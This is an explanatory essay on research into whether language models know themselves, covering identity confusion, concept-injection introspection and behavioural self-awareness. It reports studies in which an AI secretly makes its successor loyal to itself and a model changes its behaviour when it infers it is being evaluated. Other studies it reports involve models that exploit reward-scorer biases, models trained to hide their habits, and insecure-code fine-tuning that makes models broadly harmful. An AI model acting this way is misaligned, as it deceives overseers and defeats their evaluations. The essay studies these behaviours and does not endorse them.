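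A description can also influence what a model learns from rewards. Berglund and colleagues used RL to train a small model to write film reviews as the chatbot Pangolin. A cheerful review earned up to one point, and a review in German earned ten more, though the prompt did not mention this bonus. Models that had already learned about Pangolin from descriptions wrote in German 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Models without that information never discovered the bonus. After this training, the models that had learned to write in German tended to do so even when the prompt named a different chatbot, so the reward had overridden the descriptions that first led them to use German.

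In all of these experiments, the model never had to take Brad Pitt's step of working out that a description applied to itself, because the prompt specified which chatbot to imitate, or at least which company's. A 2025 experiment by Hua and co-workers, described by Marks and colleagues, partly fills this gap. They trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents describing Llama Nemotron as adding type hints, a kind of label, to its Python code only when it is being evaluated. Afterwards it did so both when told that it was being evaluated and when it could infer this. The model was therefore trained on a description of itself and could recognise when that description applied, but the documents still used its name, which it had presumably already learned to answer to.

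Berglund and colleagues suggest that a large enough network might work out which model it is during pretraining alone. They say this knowledge would make its picture of the world more accurate, even if it did not help the network predict the next word. As stated, the suggestion seems unlikely, since training does not teach a network a fact just because the fact is true. The text view does not depend on it, because a model can learn what it is from post-training or a prompt.

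### Changing what a model reads about AI

Berglund and colleagues trained models on their descriptions after pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* describes a much larger experiment, in which researchers changed the text about AI in the pretraining data. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They removed most discussion of AI from the first model's data, along with text about hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, and left the second model's data unchanged. The other two models were trained on the unchanged data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved badly (for the third model) or well (for the fourth).

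The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning that it served the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. In one scenario, an AI designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the main set of questions but not those in a second set, which tested whether the effect generalized. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. Its last column shows results on the main set after SFT and DPO, without a system prompt.

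| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, main set | Base model, second set | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 31 |
| Left as it was | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| More AI behaving badly | 51 | 40 | 27 |
| More AI behaving well | 9 | 6 | 13 |

The effect of the documents about good behaviour is large, carries over to the second set and mostly survives post-training. The other differences are less certain. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%. The order of the options most influenced the model trained on ordinary text. Its 45% may therefore partly reflect poor comprehension of the questions, which would exaggerate how much harm ordinary writing about AI does. The researchers also trained only one model in each condition, at about $35,000 each, so they could not measure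 how much the results vary between training runs.

Surprisingly, after post-training, the model that had seen extra examples of bad behaviour throughout pretraining made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure may make the behaviour easier for post-training to target. When they added the documents only in the last tenth of base training or later, the models chose the misaligned action 67% or 74% of the time before post-training and about 45% of the time after it. Marks and colleagues cite this research as showing that descriptions of malign AI make the finished assistant more malign, but in these models that happened only when the descriptions came late.

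The kind of text also mattered. Fiction with a kind AI companion, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, worked less well than the synthetic documents, perhaps because so much of it is about other things. Other stories featured a well-behaved invented entity that was not an AI. When the researchers told a model trained on these stories that it was this entity, it made fewer misaligned choices than the model trained on ordinary text. This might mean that a network can learn a role from text whatever the role is called. But the researchers had also removed most discussion of AI from that model's training data, and that alone was enough to lower the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%.

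*Alignment Pretraining* is good evidence that when a model is told it is an AI, it behaves the way its training text leads it to expect an AI to behave. It does not measure self-knowledge directly. Researchers told the base models at the start of each prompt that they were an AI, so the experiment did not test whether the models would have concluded this themselves. A model could also pick the misaligned action because it predicts that AI systems in general would do so. To test self-knowledge, researchers would have to ask each model how often it makes such choices, then check whether its answer matched its own record better than it matched the records of the other three models.

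### Models that give another model's name

If language models learn who they are from text, they should sometimes pick up someone else's identity, and some do. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models showed "identity confusion", which includes claiming to be another company's model or giving another company's links as their own. The paper also collected earlier reports of such mistakes. When questioned in Chinese, Google's Bard said that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it and denied that Google had, and it continued to say so after the user switched to English. OpenAI's GPT-4 sometimes said that it was GPT-3.

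The GPT-4 case can be explained by the model's pretraining text, which mostly describes earlier models because nobody can write about a model's behaviour before it exists. Unless the developers add the right name later, the name of the most familiar chatbot in the data is a reasonable guess at the model's own.

A rival explanation for a model's false claims about its identity is that a company took another company's model and sold it under a new name. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing the models' outputs. Versions of the same model tend to produce similar outputs, but the models that misidentified themselves produced outputs clearly different from those of the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues conclude that the false claims are hallucinations, meaning plausible inventions, and not signs of reuse.

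A company might also train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Comparing outputs is much less useful for detecting this, because a modest number of answers that include "I am ChatGPT" could teach a model the wrong name without making the rest of its writing sound like ChatGPT. A company can even do this by accident, because people post chatbot conversations online and these end up in ordinary training data.

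Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, suspect that distillation passes on a model's identity along with its abilities. They hid questions about identity in stories, puzzles and images, then asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. Among 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model plainly claimed a false identity ranged from near zero for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano and xAI's Grok-4.1-fast to 82% for the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.5. Some prompts set up fictional situations, so a few models may have been playing along, although Krishna and Jain counted hedged or role-played answers separately.

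Krishna and Jain did not know which models had trained on whose answers, so they could not test their explanation. The problem can shrink quickly, however. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between two successive versions of the Chinese model Kimi, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer versions more carefully on their own identity, but they have no direct evidence of this.

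A controlled experiment could test what leads a model to claim to be another assistant. Researchers could train some copies of a base model on the other assistant's answers, some on the same answers with the assistant's name removed, and some on news articles about the assistant. If the copies trained without the name still claimed to be the other assistant, its style alone would be enough to transmit an identity. If the copies trained on news articles did so, training on the assistant's answers would not be necessary.

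The model gets its name from text, whichever source matters most. Nothing in a network's activity could reveal that its developers call it Gemini, just as a child can't discover its own name by moving its arms. This supports the text view less than it seems to, because it is true on every view. A model that gets its name wrong might still have accurate information about its behaviour or its current state.

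### Models that have never read about AI

A stronger test would use a model whose training text contains nothing about language models. Models trained only on old text, such as talkie-1930, come close. Their training text still includes fiction about machines that talk and think (the word "robot" dates from a Czech play of 1920), but nothing about chatbots, neural networks or AI companies.

If language models learn who they are from text, a model trained only on text written before language models existed should not describe itself as anything like one until somebody tells it that it is one. When asked what it is, it should describe itself as some kind of person found in old books and letters, or perhaps as a mechanical man. If it instead described itself, in the vocabulary of its time, as a device that works out which word should come next, that information would have to come from somewhere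 other than text.

No one seems to have published a test of how a model like Talkie-1930 answers when asked what it is. Fine-tuning could distort the results of such a test. Talkie-1930's fine-tuning used modern language models as judges, and these could favour answers that sound like a modern assistant. The model might then learn to talk like a chatbot without having read about one. The fairest test would compare the base model, before fine-tuning, with an equally large model trained on modern text.

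The researchers could also offer several descriptions in old-fashioned English, such as a clerk, a novelist and a calculating machine that composes sentences, and ask the model which one fits the writer of the reply. A model that lacked the word "chatbot" could still answer. The nearest existing substitute for such a model is the *Alignment Pretraining* model trained on data with most discussion of AI removed, but it kept some basic knowledge of AI, and its prompts stated what it was.

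## The view that self-reports need no self-model

The sceptical view agrees with the text view that chatbots get their vocabulary for describing themselves from text. It adds that text, together with what any capable reader could work out, also explains why some of these descriptions are correct. For example, a model that says it tends to give in when users push back may be repeating a common observation about chatbots. Sceptics only have to show that the evidence can be explained without self-models, not that language models lack them.

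### Where the sentences come from

Human writing is full of people describing their own minds, so a network can learn to produce such descriptions without having anything to describe. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) deny that a model is introspecting when it describes the process behind its own "creative" writing. They do accept a model's correct inference of its temperature setting as a minimal case of introspection, though presumably one without conscious experience. A sceptic about self-models can accept this too, since other models infer the temperature just as well.

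Researchers can sometimes trace a model's self-description to its training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) counts how often the phrase "as an AI language model" occurs in the training data of two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The phrase never occurs in the Pile, a collection of text that predates most chatbot transcripts. In Dolma, a newer collection, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens. In the example conversations used for supervised fine-tuning, it occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens, about 10,000 times more often than in Dolma. Developers chose those conversations, so they largely decided how the model talks about itself.

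The finished OLMo 2 model's description of itself also depended on how the request was worded. Asked whether it was conscious, it answered no in 23 of 25 replies. Told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it answered yes in 19 of 25. When it had to answer in one word without hedging, it answered yes 9 times and no 15 times. Asked for a diary entry as itself, it almost always described a human day, with walks by a river or a jog through a park.

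Šekrst argues that a self-report is evidence of an inner state only if "I" refers to the system producing the report and the state helps to cause the report. A trained denial of consciousness fails this test just as a trained claim does. This seems right, and it usefully corrects people who dismiss the claims but quote the denials. However, the models had at most 1.4 billion parameters. Knowing where a model learned a sentence also doesn't settle what causes the model to use it, since children learn the word "pain" from other people and their pain still causes them to say it.

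*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured denial on a much larger scale, in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. DeTure asked each model which creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, had it write a response, and then asked it to describe and rate what writing it had been like. Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations and denied having experiences in 18.0% of the final surveys. Conversations that began with a denial ended with one 52 to 63% of the time, compared with 10 to 16% for the rest.

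In 84 of the 115 models, denial occurred in at most a quarter of conversations at either stage. Kimi-K2.5 denied having preferences in 2.5% of conversations but denied having experiences in all of them. DeTure calls such denials trained misrepresentation, arguing that a model shows a preference when it picks a prompt. But DeTure did not examine how any of the models were trained, and a model can pick a prompt on request without having a preference in any sense beyond making that choice. The survey also cited research on introspection before asking its questions, which may have encouraged models to claim experiences. The results are better evidence that the answers depend on the model and the question than that the models' claims or denials are true.

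### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Accuracy alone can't refute the sceptics, so the test is privileged access: a model has to beat an outsider with the same evidence. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed an experiment to apply it:

1. They gave Llama 70B a short task, such as completing a sentence, and recorded a property of its reply, such as the second character.
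2. They fine-tuned Llama to answer hypothetical questions about such properties: if you were given this task, what would the second character of your response be?
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour.
4. They asked both models about Llama's behaviour on new kinds of task, without letting either write out any reasoning.

They then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed.

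| Model making the prediction | Accuracy about Llama 70B | Accuracy about GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage does not come from one model being more capable. More data would probably not have closed the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

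Binder and colleagues also changed the behaviour of the self-predicting GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 of another model's answers, without any new examples of self-prediction. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. If it had only memorised a description of itself, its predictions should have fitted the old behaviour better.

The advantage was limited. GPT-3.5 beat its outside predictor by only 0.8 percentage points. Models predicted the main character of a story they would write, or the length of a reply, no better than if they had guessed the most common answer. GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would change its answer under pressure from a user slightly better than Llama did (76.5% against 74.5%). The training also did not consistently improve results on most other tests of self-knowledge.

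Binder and colleagues suspect that the models use self-simulation, in which the network internally works out its likely reply and then reads off the second character. This would explain why the models succeeded with short replies and failed with stories, but it would also make the result less impressive. A faulty calculator is the best predictor of its own errors because it can make them again. A simulated reply is still information about the model, much as the Sokoban agent's plan was information about what that agent would do. But it is temporary and doesn't amount to knowledge of the model's traits, which someone would want when asking whether a model is likely to deceive them.

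Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, also object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in their data and design, so GPT-4o may simply be bad at imitating Llama. A fairer comparison would use an outside model nearly identical to the one it predicts, so they tested 21 open models, including versions of the same model trained from different random starting points.

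They compared two measures of a model's knowledge of grammar. For a grammatical sentence S₁ and an ungrammatical one S₂, the model's direct preference is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P is the probability it assigns to each sentence. To get its stated preference, they asked the model which sentence is better English and compared the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. If a model has privileged access to its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match a very similar model's.

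A model's stated preferences correlated about as closely with a nearly identical model's probabilities as with its own, and the correlation did not exceed 0.25 for any pair. The results were similar when models judged which word should come next, even in nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem. Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and before such training the models in *Looking Inward* did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Models may therefore be able to learn self-prediction but not pick it up automatically. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better.

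*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) does report an advantage without training. The tasks included predicting a particular word of a model's next reply and identifying which of five similar questions had produced a given reply. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But most comparisons were between models from different families, so the objection about similarity applies here too.

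In their most interesting experiment, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to produce randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its replies to 500 questions. They then asked it, "What will my first word likely be?" The model had never been trained on that question, yet it gave the assigned word more often than before the fine-tuning. Because the words were assigned at random, the model could not have got them from general knowledge about AI.

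This rules out one sceptical explanation but does not establish privileged access, since an outsider trained on the same random words might have learned them too. The model could also have been repeating a word it associated with each question, especially because Naphade and colleagues let it choose only among the 50 possible labels. They could test this by asking for a different word, such as the first word another model would say. If the model gave the same answer, its answer would not depend on the word "my".

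### Putting a concept into the network

Self-prediction concerns behaviour. Whether a model can report its current state is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because nobody has an independent record of what the state is. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey got around this by creating the state himself through concept injection:

1. He recorded a Claude model's internal activity when it received the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracted its average activity for the same request with other words. The difference is a steering vector for bread.
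2. He told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and that some trials would include an injection and others would not.
3. In the injection trials, he added the vector at one layer, beginning just before the question and continuing through the reply.
4. He asked whether the model detected an injected thought and, if so, what it was about.
5. Another model judged the reply. A success had to be coherent, claim detection, name the right concept, and claim detection before mentioning the concept.

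Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the production versions of Claude never claimed to detect one.

The order of events matters because the vector also makes the model more likely to talk about bread. Once the model has written "bread", it can infer from the odd word that something is wrong, as any reader could. If it claims detection first, the text up to that point is the same as in a trial without an injection, so only the network's internal activity can account for the different answer. Human writing about introspection could teach a model how to describe a strange thought, but not in which trials to report one.

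Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply made the model more likely to say yes. They did not make it say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model also still detected 18% of injections when it could discuss a concept of its choice without claiming detection, so its claims were not just a way to bring up the injected concept, such as bread.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activity before that word, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The model was therefore using its earlier internal activity to judge whether an output was its own. A predictor needs similar information to avoid treating its own actions as evidence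 from somebody else.

The model still usually failed. After an injection of "ocean", it denied noticing anything and then remarked on how calm the ocean was. Stronger injections could confuse it about its identity. When Lindsey asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, two of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. He also warns that the model may have invented details of how an injection felt.

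### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

The best sceptical reply is that a model may detect that something is odd without access to what it is. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 405B. At the best layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of usable replies and Llama in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than about 14% of the time at any layer. Neither model gave false alarms, but Qwen had only 30 control trials, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%.

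Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial access to the concept, it should have made near misses, such as "flour" for "bread". Wrong guesses came earlier, about 12 words into the reply, while correct names took about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. When the injection stopped before the reply began, detection changed little, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often at the later layers. This suggests that continued steering, rather than recognition, often produced the correct name.

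Some of Qwen's yes answers also had nothing to do with detecting an injection. At one strong setting, the injected model claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the detection question, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that the models introspect, at least at some layers. They compare this to an influential account of human introspection, in which people notice that something has happened in their minds and then invent an explanation.

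*Can LLMs Introspect?* takes the objection further. In Lindsey's experiment, an injection was the only thing that made a trial unusual, so the researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, without injecting anything into its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injections in these trials. Even when they could answer "textual manipulation", they did not reliably distinguish the prompts from injections.

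*Can LLMs Introspect?* acknowledges that a model might know it has a strange thought even if it can't tell where the thought came from. The researchers' deeper point is that a system's reports can depend on its internal state without the system needing to represent that state as its own. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeded a threshold, and its reports could be very accurate.

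Researchers have replied by looking for the mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that no single "yes" direction explains detection in Gemma 3 27B. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, pushing the activity from the first concept towards the second triggered detection, and so did pushing it the opposite way. A single direction could explain at most one of these results. The researchers traced detection to features in earlier layers that respond to a disturbance and suppress later features that produce a default "no".

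They also found that training models to refuse requests can hide this ability. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activity, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. This complicates the argument from trained denial, since training can produce a denial that is wrong about what the network can detect. The ability appears during post-training rather than in base models. But the researchers agree with Lederman and Mahowald that detecting an injection and naming it depend largely on different mechanisms.

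*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked models to locate an injection instead of identifying what it was about. The prompt contained ten marked words, and the model had to name the one the researchers had altered, or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output. Three models found the right word in 44 to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. One group of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words, affected whether the model reported a change. One or two heads in a later layer affected which position it named, and redirecting their attention often changed the answer.

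Zou and colleagues argue that detecting a disturbance can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. That is reasonable if the report depends on the internal change and the model could not have inferred the change from the text. But they tested only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, which inflates the scores. Performance was also fragile. When the digit labels were in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

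Finding a disturbance may also require very little. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences inside the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and used a linear probe to find which one:

| Stage of the network | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

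Before training, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time. Attention spreads a disturbance to later words even in an untrained network, so the architecture supplies some of the information and training teaches the model to report it. Ordinary prediction never involves finding injected vectors, so the skill may be a by-product of learning to look up information in earlier text. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from the first layer to the seventh, the finished model's accuracy fell to 37.7%.

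These experiments refute the strictest sceptical view, that models' reports about themselves never depend on anything beyond training text and the prompt. They support very limited self-knowledge, in which a model can detect that something has changed and, sometimes, where. This does not make a model's account of its motives or feelings any more reliable.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

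A modified location test could help distinguish inner access from the sceptics' explanations. Researchers could train a model on documents stating that the altered sentence in such experiments is usually the third, then show it nine sentences, with the sixth visibly out of place, and inject a vector into the eighth. A model relying on its training text should answer "three", a model reasoning from the prompt should answer "six", and a model with access to its internal activity should answer "eight". Varying the positions would rule out a preference for one number. If the answers matched the injected position despite both false clues, sceptics would have to accept that the model has privileged access to the injection's location. If the answers matched either clue instead, the earlier successes would look much less important.

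To test self-reports about behaviour, researchers could combine the designs of Binder and Song. They would train two near-identical models from different random starting points, then train each to predict its own replies and the other's. Equal accuracy would suggest that the advantage in *Looking Inward* came from differences between model families. An advantage for each model on its own replies would show privileged access. If that advantage extended to long replies that a network can't simulate before answering, self-simulation would be a less likely explanation.

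To test whether a model can access the content of an injected concept, researchers could inject one of two concepts that it detects equally often, stop the injection before the reply, and ask the model to choose between them with its first word. Lederman and Mahowald's account predicts that the model would guess. But a correct choice could also result from the injection's lingering push towards the concept's name, so the model should answer with an arbitrary label for each concept instead.

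To answer the threshold objection, researchers would need a different kind of evidence: a part of the network whose removal makes reports about a state inaccurate while leaving the state and its ordinary effects intact. After the removal, for example, a model might answer questions as well as before but no longer be able to say which answers it was unsure of. Zou and colleagues' attention heads are a start, but they report a disturbance that the experimenters created. A similar mechanism for naturally arising uncertainty would be much harder for sceptics to explain away.

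## Whether self-description follows behaviour, and behaviour follows self-description

An injected concept is a temporary state, but people who ask a chatbot about itself more often want to know about lasting habits, such as whether it takes risks or writes safe code. If a model has a self-model of these habits, training that changes its behaviour should also change how it describes itself, and vice versa. Researchers have found both effects, but each can also arise without a self-model.

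### Models that describe habits nobody described to them

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and five colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. One set of examples showed risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller but certain one, without labelling either option as risky. When asked about themselves, models trained on these examples could say that they were risk-seeking, and models fine-tuned on insecure code could say that their code was insecure. In a game called Make Me Say, a model learned to get another player to say a particular word without using the word itself, and it could later identify that word.

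Betley and colleagues define behavioural self-awareness as a model's ability to describe a behaviour it learned in training without having seen a description of it. This is a form of out-of-context reasoning, because the prompt contains no examples of the behaviour.

One way to test the link between behaviour and self-description is to reverse the training and see whether the self-description changes back. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff did this with three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They fine-tuned each model on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or on 6,000 examples of insecure code, either of which can make a model broadly harmful. They then trained the same models on right answers or secure code.

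At each stage, a judge model scored the harmfulness of the models' replies to 320 provocative prompts. The models also rated themselves in four ways. In one, they chose between two words, such as "harmless" and "harmful". In another, they answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
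|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| The same, then right answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| The same, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Both scores were close to zero before any of this training. The measured score counts only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, so comparing changes makes more sense than comparing levels. Across all 15 versions of the models, the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.79.

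The trivia models' self-ratings recovered much more than their behaviour did. The full-sized model's measured harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, so the two smaller models must still have averaged about 0.56. These two rated themselves far less harmful than before but still gave many harmful replies. Anyone relying on their self-reports would have concluded too early that the second round of training had worked.

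A simpler explanation is that the trivia models called themselves harmful because they had learned to give wrong answers. If such a model treats "harmless" as the right answer to a question about itself, it will say that it is harmful, and the statement will be true by accident. Its self-rating would then improve as soon as it learned to answer correctly again, whether or not its other replies changed. A useful control would be to have the models rate other models' replies, as *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) does, because a habit of answering wrongly should distort those ratings too.

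The code models did not learn to answer questions wrongly, so their shift, though smaller, is better evidence that self-description follows behaviour. But their answers to a questionnaire about moral values sometimes leaned the opposite way from their summary of those values, which Vaugrante and colleagues attribute partly to ambiguous questions.

### How small a change is enough

If describing a new habit required a model to update a detailed picture of itself, we might expect this to take a substantial change to the network. Researchers can limit the size of the change with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Ordinary fine-tuning can alter every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W. For an input x, the layer's output becomes

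h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where the rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α sets the size of the change. If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 change to it has only 8,000. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the change equals α(a·x)b. The input determines how hard this pushes the network's activity and in which of two opposite directions, but the push is always along the same line.

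In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated Betley's three tasks with a rank-1 change to one matrix in one layer. They used two target words in Make Me Say, "ring" and "spring". They also tried to replace the fine-tuning with a steering vector, either extracted from the fine-tuned model's activity or trained directly. The table shows the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

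| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Extracted steering vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained steering vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The smallest change did about as well as the large one on risky choices and insecure code, and somewhat worse on both words in Make Me Say. An extracted steering vector could replace the rank-1 change, but this is less surprising because a rank-1 change can only push along one line. The trained vectors are more informative because they reached the same result without any LoRA.

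Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, had already found something similar with larger changes. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices with a rank-64 change, which could have pushed the model's activity in many directions. They then recorded what the change added to that activity while the model read a training example and an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay along almost the same line for both texts. For the model trained to play safe, the words this direction favoured most included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduction" in several languages.

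Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a general representation of the concept from its earlier training, and that many parts of the network use it. Fine-tuning amplifies this representation. A model pushed towards "risk" then picks the gamble, and says "risk" when asked what it prefers. The same training causes both the behaviour and the correct self-description, but nothing in the network needs to represent the model itself. By Yetman's standard, a push that is the same for every input cannot even carry information within that network.

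If this deflationary reading is right, pushing a model towards a concept should improve its self-description only when the true description uses words that the push favours. If training pushes the model away from words that the true description requires, its self-description should get worse.

An experiment on recipes comes close to testing this. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid five ingredients, including garlic and butter, without stating the rule. One version learned by SFT from recipes in which a program had replaced those ingredients. Another learned by RL, with a reward that rose with the number of the five ingredients a recipe left out.

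| Measure | Before training | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists free of all five | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Ingredients it named as ones it avoids (of five) | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Dishes for which it said a chef would use at least one | 93% | 36% | 14% |

The models learned the behaviour and became worse at describing it, as the deflationary reading predicts. To say "I avoid garlic", a model has to write "garlic", which its training discouraged. The last row of the table supports this explanation, since the models also stopped mentioning the ingredients when the question was about somebody else. Agarwal added 20 examples of the correct self-description to the SFT data, but the models still could not list the ingredients.

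The trained model did better when Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use in each dish. Its answers matched the recipes it then wrote 87.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for guessing from how often it avoided each ingredient. However, listing the ingredients for a dish is nearly the same task as writing its recipe, so the model may have been repeating the behaviour rather than describing it.

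Agarwal also tried to teach the model to distinguish itself from others. A second reward favoured avoiding the ingredients when the prompt asked what the model would use, and including them when it asked what a chef would use. As one score rose the other fell, and the model ended up including the ingredients in nearly every dish, whoever the prompt asked about. The change to the network was small, so a larger one might have worked.

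### Reports and choices with a shared cause

The results of *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* are harder to explain on the deflationary reading. In the study, Qwen3-32B learned to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had a random positive or negative weight pᵢ for each of five attributes xᵢ, such as noise and price. The attributes were scaled from 0 to 1, and the right choice was the option with the higher Σpᵢxᵢ. In a separate conversation, the model had to state the weights it had used for a character, a task it had never practised.

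| Point in training | Match between choices and true weights (r) | Match between stated weights and choices (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

A constant push towards one concept can't explain the second row. One character may like quiet machines and another noisy ones, so the model needs a separate record for each character. Common sense can't explain the result either, because the weights were random.

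The researchers then looked for the cause of the accurate reports. They used small additional adapters to teach new characters to the early and late versions of the model, and estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in the 32 adapters that produced accurate reports (average similarity 0.34) than in the 32 that did not (0.08), though the groups overlapped. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other. In the accurate group, 8 to 12 times fewer parts were enough to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. This suggests that choices and reports in these models depended partly on the same stored information.

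Whether a network can report what it has learned seems to depend on where it stored the information. When the researchers trained all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, it learned to make the right choices but could not report the weights. It reported them much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. A plausible reason is that later layers can already put preferences into words, but only if the information reaches them from earlier layers.

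These reports are about fictional characters, so they don't show that the model has a record of itself, though they suggest how it could have one. If the Assistant is another character the network plays, as Marks and colleagues propose, the network could store and describe the Assistant's habits in the same way as Gregor Samsa's.

Other evidence suggests that models store more about their habits than they normally report. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of versions of a model, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that made any version describe its habit. Without the adapter, Qwen3 models of every size described their habits less than 10% of the time. With it, the rate for habits absent from the adapter's training data was 37.7% at the smallest size and 77.3% at 14 billion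 parameters.

The adapter also drew at least one correct description from 50 of 56 models that other researchers had trained to hide their habits. Even a single fixed vector, added at one layer, more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter brings out an ability the models already have.

That is plausible, but the adapter was trained on hundreds of fine-tuned models and may have learned to decode the traces that fine-tuning leaves. In that case it would be more like a probe that outputs sentences than like the model's own self-knowledge. It also produced many false positives, often by attributing behaviours from its training set to models that lacked them.

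One of the harder cases was a model that had learned to exploit dozens of biases in the systems that score chatbots' answers. With the adapter, the model reported 16 of 52 such habits, compared with 2 without it. It never mentioned their shared aim of getting high scores. A model whose self-knowledge was organised around that aim should have been able to state it.

### Descriptions that change behaviour

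Researchers sometimes change a model's behaviour when they only mean to improve its self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of their own past behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before fine-tuning. The improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours.

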